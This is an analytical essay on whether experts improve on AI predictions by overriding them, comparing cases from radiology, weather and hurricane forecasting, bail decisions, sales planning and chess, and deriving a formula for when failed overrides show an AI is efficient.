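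Reviews of medical AI give opposite impressions depending on what they compare. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 86% of 140 reports were positive, but those reports compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* and found that teams rarely achieved full complementarity, which means outperforming both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

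There are exceptions. In an inventory-management experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who had the final say over a language model's proposals scored about 10% higher than the better of people alone and the model alone.

### Short experiments with little feedback

Most of the pooled experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included any such feedback.

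Results were somewhat better with feedback, especially when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, the average *g* was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though the plausible range for the second figure ran from −0.18 to 0.48. An explanation may help people only if they can find out whether it was any good. However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

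Many participants were also students or online workers, not experts. Medical Economics counts at least 20 medical experiments among the 106, and the type of participant made no significant difference to the average result. Some of the AI systems were mediocre, such as one that judged 73% of hotel reviews correctly. But a better AI would leave people fewer errors to fix, so the weakness of these systems doesn't suggest that overriding stronger ones would work better.

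### The nine cases compared

Bail judges and sales planners have separate rows below because their overrides of simple formulas had different results.

| Who overrides | What the machine predicts | Machine scored alone? | Experts' extra information | When experts learn the outcome | Effect of overrides on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Temperature, rain | Yes, but mostly before AI models | Newer observations | Within days | Little difference from the best blends |
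| Hurricane forecasters | Track, wind speed | Yes | Aircraft measurements | Within days | Harmed tracks, helped some wind forecasts |
| Structural biologists | Protein shapes | Yes | Sometimes, such as related complexes | After the contest | Little difference when choosing among AlphaFold's predictions |
| Radiologists | Disease on a scan | In experiments | Patient history | Often never | Harmed on prostate scans, mixed on chest X-rays |
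| Breast-screening readers | Cancer | In some studies | Earlier mammograms | Up to several years later | Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers |
| Doctors using language models | Diagnosis, treatment | In several trials | None in written cases | Varies | Harmed or made little difference |
| Doctors receiving sepsis alerts | Sepsis | Yes | What they see at the bedside | Usually within days | Not measured |
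| Bail judges | Missed court dates, new arrests | Estimated | Full charges, officers' warnings | Never for people they detain | Harmed for about 90% of judges in one city |
| Sales planners | Sales | Yes | Sometimes, such as promotions | Within weeks | Helped when lowering forecasts, raised the average error when raising them |
| Chess players | Best move | Until 2017 | Knowledge of engines' weaknesses | At the end of the game | Probably helped in 2005, little difference by 2017 |

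Overrides did the clearest harm among judges, radiologists and doctors, who may never learn whether an override was right. Weather forecasters, sales planners and chess players find out sooner, and their overrides had smaller or mixed effects. This fits Berger and colleagues' argument, but hurricane tracks are an exception, and the machines also differ in quality. Feedback may also need to be specific. The radiologists reading prostate scans did not measurably improve after seeing their overall accuracy, from which they could not have learned that they were mostly wrong when they rejected all-clears.

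### Accepting wrong output and rejecting right output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide automation bias into acting on bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A doctor who misses sepsis because no alert appeared would be making the second mistake.

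In the second round of the prostate-scan study by Chen and colleagues, the same radiologists rejected 112 of the AI's 608 correct answers (18%) and accepted 131 of its 192 wrong ones (68%). Some of that acceptance may not be automation bias, because a radiologist could have made the same mistake without the AI.

A reader study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* isolates automation bias better. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the researchers gave a wrong suggestion, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged trust. The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong output lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points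 overall and 9.6 among students.

Algorithm aversion was the larger problem in the kidney trial, where doctors rejected about half of the correct suggestions that could have fixed their answers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. Experts are often more resistant to algorithmic advice, according to research cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

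MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies in which people preferred AI if they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. One example is forecasting product sales, yet sales planners often change their software's forecasts, so preferring AI in a survey evidently doesn't stop people from editing its output at work.

General advice to trust AI more, or less, reduces one of the two tendencies and increases the other. Adding citations to a language model's answers had both effects on doctors. Kahn and colleagues tested more selective trust with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, who had to identify aircraft. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Members of the public of similar age and education hardly distinguished between extensively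 tested and less tested advisers.

Greater accuracy can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people missed more of a machine's errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This could be one reason radiologists came to reject fewer lung-clot alerts.

### Experts may know nothing the machine doesn't

This explanation fits recent chess best. A player and an engine see the same board, and by 2017 the player's knowledge of engines' weaknesses did almost nothing to improve tournament results. The explanation may also fit the choice among AlphaFold 3's predictions for single proteins, where an expert's inspection made no measurable improvement.

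Medicine is an exception. The chest X-ray study found that radiologists' opinions could have improved the AI's predictions. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports a larger test, which combined 40,762 sets of diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and models did better than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models.

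The comparison with groups of models is the most informative because any second opinion can cancel out some random errors, even if it brings no new knowledge. The doctors contributed something that additional models did not. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to systematic differences between the errors of people and machines. Software combined the answers, so the doctors did not have to recognize which of the models' diagnoses were wrong.

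An equal score is weak evidence that experts have nothing to add. A forecaster who matches a blend of models may be making only trivial changes, or good and bad ones that cancel out. Novak and colleagues found that large changes to temperature forecasts helped more than small ones, which suggests that forecasters did have something to add, at least when they were correcting a single model.

### Experts may weigh what they know badly

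*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't. Suppose a planner knows about a promotion in one month out of ten, and every forecast turns out too low by these amounts:

| Forecast | Error in each ordinary month | Error in the promotion month | Average error |
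|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 4 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Planner | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |
| Halfway between them | 8 | 36 | 10.8 |
| Formula, except planner for the promotion | 4 | 12 | 4.8 |

In this example, the planner's knowledge could halve the formula's error, but averaging the planner's forecast with the formula's every month makes the forecasts worse, as would giving the planner's opinion any other fixed weight.

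On chest X-rays, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general model around the same problem, where AI helps only by adding to what a person already knows. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who fact-checked with AI responded too little to it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence rather than because they underrated the AI.

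Poor weighting is the best explanation for the chest X-ray results and a likely one for the kidney trial. It also fits the weaker bail judges, who treated a missing telephone number as a sign of risk even though it predicted little.

### Experts may override too often or by too much

Sales planners are the clearest example of experts making overly large changes, since their increases were typically about twice as large as they should have been. The problem for temperature forecasters was instead that their small changes achieved little. They could have saved work by making fewer changes, but shrinking the large ones might have reduced accuracy.

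In hiring, managers who more often overruled the job test made worse hires. But the better bail judges overrode their formula at least as often as the others, so how often they overrode it can't explain the difference between them. Radiologists reading prostate scans would have been more accurate if they had rejected fewer of the AI's all-clears and more of its wrong cancer calls. In Fairbanks, forecasters changed the blend's temperatures too little.

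### The score may leave out what experts are protecting

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping in a process where AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Comparing the kinds of errors experts add with the kinds they remove can show whether this is happening. On prostate scans, radiologists' overrides raised more false alarms without catching more cancers, so fear of missing cancer can't justify those overrides as a whole. Bail judges did no better when researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

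The explanation works better for breast screening, where readers accept some missed cancers to spare many women needless tests. It also fits the retailer whose planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, although researchers scored their numbers as sales forecasts. Hurricane forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their tracks steady, and this choice accounts for an unknown part of their deficit.

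### Cases the data can't settle

Hurricane forecasters could record their best estimate of the track before smoothing it for the public, so that errors from deliberate smoothing can be separated from errors of judgment. Everyday weather forecasting needs a simpler test, which is to score forecasters' edits to a blend that includes AI models, and nobody has done this yet.

For sepsis, researchers would have to record which alerts doctors dismiss. The newer version of Epic's model gives more useful warnings than the first, so its dismissed alerts would be a better test. Checking the lung-clot overrides would require a blind rereading of the original scans, and the AI warnings that radiologists rejected in Germany and Stockholm need longer follow-up.

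The question could be settled most easily in correspondence chess. Organizers could enter an engine without human help in a strong tournament, give it the same computers and thinking time as the human players, and count how many points the players gain by departing from its moves.

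## Does a failed override show that the AI is efficient?

Suppose that skilled, motivated experts see an AI's prediction, have information the AI lacks, and change the prediction whenever they think it is wrong. If their changes don't improve accuracy, this suggests that they can't predict the AI's errors, which would make the AI efficient relative to them. If they could tell that a forecast was too low, for example, they would raise it and make it more accurate.

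Economists have long disagreed about the same inference for stock prices, that the market must be efficient if experts can't beat it. Malkiel (2005), in *Reflections on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, argues that if prices were often irrational and returns predictable, professional fund managers would easily beat index funds. Professional managers don't beat them in the United States or abroad. In an earlier debate reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Malkiel said the median fund trailed the index by about two percentage points.

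Richard Thaler, Malkiel's opponent in that debate, agreed that beating the market is hard but denied that this makes prices right. Unpredictable prices, he said, "may be very wrong". An AI can likewise be efficient and still make large errors, as long as nobody can foresee them. One of Thaler's examples is a stronger objection. 3Com owned 95% of Palm and planned to give its shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share, so the two prices should have moved together. But on Palm's first day of trading, Palm soared and 3Com fell. Malkiel agreed that this was a mistake and had tried to bet against Palm, but couldn't borrow the shares.

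Malkiel could see the error but had no way to profit from it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, calls a market like this inexploitable, which is a weaker property than efficiency. For example, people may know that houses in a city are overpriced but have no way to make money by betting that prices will fall. Experts whose overrides fail may similarly know something about the AI's errors but not how to use it.

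### When an override fails but still contains information

A short calculation shows how this can happen with a numerical forecast. Let *A* be the AI's forecast, *Y* the true value and *d* the expert's shift, which is the final forecast minus the AI's. Suppose the AI's error is related to the shift like this:

*Y* − *A* = *b* × *d* + *noise*

The noise averages zero and is unrelated to *d*. The number *b* is the share of the expert's shift that is justified on average. If *b* is 1, the shifts are the right size. If it is 0, they are unrelated to the AI's errors, and if it is negative, they tend to go the wrong way.

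After the override, the remaining error is (*b* − 1) × *d* + *noise*. Squaring and averaging gives:

*AI's mean squared error* = *b*² × *mean d*² + *noise variance*

*expert's mean squared error* = (1 − *b*)² × *mean d*² + *noise variance*

The expert's error is smaller than the AI's only if (1 − *b*)² is less than *b*², that is, if *b* is above 1/2. But the AI is efficient relative to this expert only if *b* is 0, because otherwise the expert's shift predicts the direction of the AI's error. If *b* is between 0 and 1/2, the overrides reduce accuracy even though the AI is not efficient.

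Suppose the noise variance is 400 and the shifts are typically about 10 units, so the mean of *d*² is 100. The best blend of the two forecasts applies only the justified part of each shift, *b* × *d*.

| *b* | AI alone | Expert | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 409 | 449 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 425 | 425 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 464 | 404 | 400 |

(Mean squared errors.)

With *b* = 0.3, an expert who raises a forecast by 10 should have raised it by 3. Raising it by 3 would have improved on the AI's forecast, but raising it by 10 makes it less accurate.

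When the expert and the AI are equally accurate, *b* is 1/2. A tie is therefore evidence against efficiency, provided the expert changed the forecasts by more than a trivial amount. Anyone who has the AI's forecasts, the final forecasts and the outcomes can work out *b* by rearranging the two formulas:

*b* = 1/2 − (*expert's mean squared error* − *AI's mean squared error*) / (2 × *mean d*²)

This takes a fair amount of data. In the example, the standard error of *b* is about 2/√*n* for *n* independent forecasts, so a researcher would need about 180 forecasts for an estimate of 0.3 to be two standard errors from zero. Suitable data already exist for chest X-rays. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses 2,385 readings from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists saw the AI's prediction but no patient history.

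An estimate of zero would not fully show that the AI is efficient either, because experts may know things they don't act on. For example, the forecasters in Fairbanks left the blend's warm overnight forecasts almost unchanged for weeks, so there would have been few adjustments to analyse.

### What the inference assumes about experts

The original argument works for an ideal expert. Someone who knew that only 30% of their usual shift was justified would make only 30% of that shift and improve the forecast, so their overrides would fail only if they had nothing to add. The argument therefore assumes that experts know how much weight their own judgment deserves. The radiologists who read chest X-rays didn't know this, since they treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had seen in the same image.

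It also assumes that experts make changes only to improve accuracy. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, notes that people may adjust a computer's forecast to feel that it is theirs, or to justify their role. They may also lose trust in good software because they remember its rare large errors. Changes made for these reasons dilute the informed ones and lower *b*.

The theoretical model by Amin and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. As the AI in the model improves, it reaches a point beyond which ignoring the person gives more accurate results than letting the person use the AI. The person may still have useful information beyond that point, but misusing the AI's advice reduces accuracy more than the information improves it. The more the person and the AI rely on the same evidence, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together are more accurate than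 either alone.

Sales planners may be an example of *b* between 0 and 1. Planners at the three manufacturers typically raised forecasts about twice as much as they should have, which puts *b* close to the break-even point and fits their mixed results.

The retailer's planners did worse. Fildes and colleagues estimated from about 80% of the data how much weight the software's forecast and the planners' change each deserved, then tested those weights on the rest. On the products whose forecasts the planners had raised, the results were:

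| Forecast | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 30.3% | 26.1% |
| Planners | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| Halfway between the two | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| Reweighted | 27.4% | 21.1% |

The pattern looks like a *b* between 0 and 1/2, since the planners' full changes reduced accuracy and a reweighted version of them improved it. But the reweighting also corrected the software's own forecasts, which were worse than repeating the previous week's sales, and some or all of the improvement may have come from that correction. At the manufacturers, reweighting the raised forecasts gave an average error of 32.9%, about the same as the 32.3% from the software alone, though the median error fell from 21.0% to 18.9%.

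### The 1,000 scans again

With yes-or-no answers, an expert can also have useful information without being able to improve accuracy by overriding the AI. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the expert could tell where the AI was weak, but that means the AI was inefficient only if its own confidence wasn't already lower on those scans.

The results in that example could have come from an AI that is 58% confident in some calls and 94% confident in others, or from one that is 90% confident in every call.

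| AI | Confidence | Wrong among calls the expert reversed | Wrong among calls the expert left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded confidence | 58% | 25 of 60 (42%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Graded confidence | 94% | none reversed | 50 of 880 (6%) |
| Same confidence throughout | 90% | 25 of 60 (42%) | 75 of 940 (8%) |

When the AI's confidence was graded, the expert reversed half of the calls the AI was unsure about, but was no better than chance at choosing which half. Anyone who could see the AI's confidence would have known as much as the expert did, so the reversals are not evidence that the AI is inefficient.

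If the AI was equally confident in every call, the expert had found 60 calls on which it was badly overconfident, so the AI was inefficient. Reversing those calls still lowered accuracy. It would have been better to use the expert's doubts to cut the AI's confidence to 58% on those 60 calls and raise it to 92% on the others. That would improve the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084 without changing any answers.

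A proper test therefore has to compare cases where the AI was equally confident. Alur and colleagues used a swapping test on doctors' decisions about gut bleeding. That test can make this comparison if researchers match patients on an algorithm's prediction instead of on their records.

### Radiologists against eight chest X-ray models

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for cases that a whole set of algorithms can't tell apart but experts can. They compared eight leading models from a public competition with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the models were about equally accurate.

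On 148 of the X-rays, however, all eight models reported a collapse. The published percentages imply that 42 of those calls were wrong, or 28%. The radiologists had read the X-rays without the models, but their answers show which of these calls they would have reversed:

| Radiologist | Calls reversed | Models wrong on those calls | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 18 (51%) | +1 |
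| 2 | 49 | 20 (41%) | −9 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 (53%) | +1 |

All three were better than chance at identifying the models' mistakes. But two of them would have gained only one correct answer by reversing calls, and the third would have lost nine. A study that scored only their overrides would have found no evidence that they knew anything the models' answers lacked.

The result has two weaknesses. It is based on the models' yes-or-no answers, which leave out how confident the models were, and they may have been less confident about the calls that radiologists doubted. The reference standard was a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share habits with the three.

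A second experiment in the same paper handles confidence a little better. People looked at photos of teams that had tried an escape room and guessed whether each team had escaped. A statistical model was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of people was right 67.3% of the time. But among photos that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still helped distinguish the teams that escaped from those that didn't. The scores were grouped into only three bands, so differences in the model's scores within each band might explain part of this.

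### When the AI's confidence is no guide

Experts could use more of what they know if the AI's confidence reliably showed when it was likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The people's majority answer was right and the AI's wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between the two would have added almost nine points to the AI's accuracy. Choosing by confidence raised it only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

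Some of those 8.9% were surely lucky guesses, and the participants weren't experts. The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly on the questions the AI got wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) isolates the effect of confidence by comparing AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones. People were more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's when the AI's confidence levels were more informative. Overrides can therefore fail or succeed with equally accurate AIs, depending on how informative their confidence levels are.

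What a failed override reveals also depends on how people's errors relate to the AI's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows mathematically that if their errors are negatively correlated, a decision maker can be sure of gaining from the AI's predictions even without knowing how good its information is. When people and the AI make the same mistakes, there is less to gain, and a failed override is stronger evidence about the AI.

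### Hidden errors, other people and wrong answers

An average over many cases can hide a type of AI error that experts predict well. Suppose a forecaster's shifts have a *b* of 0.8 on frosty nights, which are one night in ten, and 0.1 on the rest. If the shifts are equally large on both kinds of night, *b* is 0.17 overall. The forecaster's overrides reduce accuracy on average, although overriding only on frosty nights would raise it. KataGo's errors with encircled groups are a more extreme example, since the program beats everyone on average. Researchers have to choose the subset before they see the results, because if they test enough subsets, the experts will look good in some by chance.

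One group's failure to improve on an AI's predictions is also weak evidence that other groups would fail. An AI may be efficient relative to one doctor but not relative to eight doctors who vote, or to the same doctor with another hour. According to Arbital's *Superintelligent*, calling an AI superintelligent should almost always imply that its estimates are efficient relative to every human and every human group.

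The opposite mistake is to assume that the few people whose overrides worked have a special skill. In the debate with Thaler, Malkiel pointed out that the 20 best funds of the 1970s had doubled the index's returns, then fell behind it in the 1980s. The better bail judges or sales planners need to keep outperforming on new cases before their results count as evidence of skill.

An error in the reference standard can bias the test in either direction. Suppose the AI's real errors are unrelated to a radiologist's shifts, so *b* is 0. If the panel that sets the standard has the same habits as the radiologist, its answers may be wrong by 30% of each shift, in the same direction. Researchers would then estimate *b* at 0.3 and wrongly conclude that the AI was inefficient. The standard can also favour the machine, as when the weather service scored the National Blend of Models against the same analysis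 that the Blend's correction was trained to match.

### Claims narrow enough to survive

An AI could still be efficient for one quantity, relative to certain people, over a certain period. Yudkowsky's advice to treat chess programs as efficient is an example, since it applies to ordinary players and not to grandmasters. In the discussion under Arbital's article on efficiency, one commenter concedes that the property is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". For example, a hospital deciding whether doctors should have the final say needs to know only whether their overrides help. Efficiency matters when the hospital wants to know whether doctors could improve accuracy in another way, such as by having their predictions blended with the AI's.

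Few of the cases support even a narrow claim:

| Quantity | People and period | Efficient? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves in ordinary tournament positions | Leading centaurs, 2017 | Probably, or nearly | They had almost no advantage over the best engine |
| Choice among AlphaFold 3's own predictions | One expert, 2024 | Possibly | His choices brought no measurable gain |
| AI flags for breast cancers diagnosed later | London arbitrators | Possibly | They cleared these women as often as women without cancer |
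| Atlantic hurricane tracks, one to three days ahead | US forecasters, 2025 | Unknown | Nobody has estimated *b* |
| Hurricane wind speeds | US forecasters, 2025 | No | Official forecasts were more accurate in the eastern Pacific |
| Daily temperatures | US forecasters, 2003 and 2016 | Probably not | They nearly tied with blends that predate AI models |
| Disease on chest X-rays | Radiologists in an experiment | No | Their opinions could have improved the AI's predictions |
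| Prostate cancer on scans | Eight radiologists | Probably not | The AI was wrong on most cancer calls they rejected |
| Written diagnoses by five language models | Groups of doctors | No | Adding doctors' answers improved on the models' |
| Sepsis, first Epic model | Treating doctors, 2018–20 | Probably not | Scores rose after doctors had already acted |
| Bail formula | The better 10% of judges in one city | Probably not | They did better than the formula |
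| Sales forecasts | Planners at three manufacturers, 2003–05 | No | They usually knew which way the software was off |
| Go moves and evaluations | People who know the loop attack, until at least 2024 | No | They could foresee KataGo's mistake |

Chess offers the best evidence that the AI is efficient because its players came closest to the ideal expert. They had prize money to play for, knew the engines well and could accept the engine's move whenever they had no better idea. The claim doesn't cover fortresses or very closed positions, and it applies to the engine's moves rather than its evaluations. The argument that a tie counts against efficiency doesn't apply here, since players can't average two moves. But the 2017 event had only about 20 games per entrant, too few to rule out that overriding the engine gave an advantage of some tens of rating points.

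The only evidence for the AlphaFold claim is Arne Elofsson's entries. The claim applies to choosing among finished predictions for typical proteins and complexes, but not to the shortened proteins for which a biologist could foresee prediction errors.

The claim about breast cancer is even narrower, because it covers only cancers that earlier readers had missed, which are bound to be hard for people to see. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite Leibig and colleagues (2022), who found that combining the strengths of radiologists and AI improved screening beyond what either achieved alone. So radiologists can probably still improve accuracy in breast screening as a whole.

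For prostate scans, the AI's confidence probably can't explain the result. An AI with accurate probabilities that always gives the more likely answer should be right at least half the time in any group of calls selected by confidence level. But the AI was wrong on 64% of the cancer calls that radiologists rejected. Confidence could still explain this if the developers had set a low cut-off, so that the AI called cancer at probabilities below 50%.

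Hurricane tracks are an open case, because the official forecasts were clearly less accurate than DeepMind's but may still have contained useful information. Two days ahead in the Atlantic in 2025, the official track missed by 49.2 nautical miles on average and the AI's by 41.4. A rough calculation can treat these averages as root-mean-square errors, whose squares differ by about 707. In the formula for *b*, *d* is then the distance between the two predicted positions. If the tracks were typically 27 nautical miles apart, *b* would be about zero, and the forecasters' departures from the AI contained no information about its errors. If they were typically 40 nautical miles apart, *b* would be about 0.28, and moving the AI's track about a quarter of the way towards the official one would have made it more accurate. The hurricane center has the forecasts and best tracks needed to find out which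 distance is closer to the truth.
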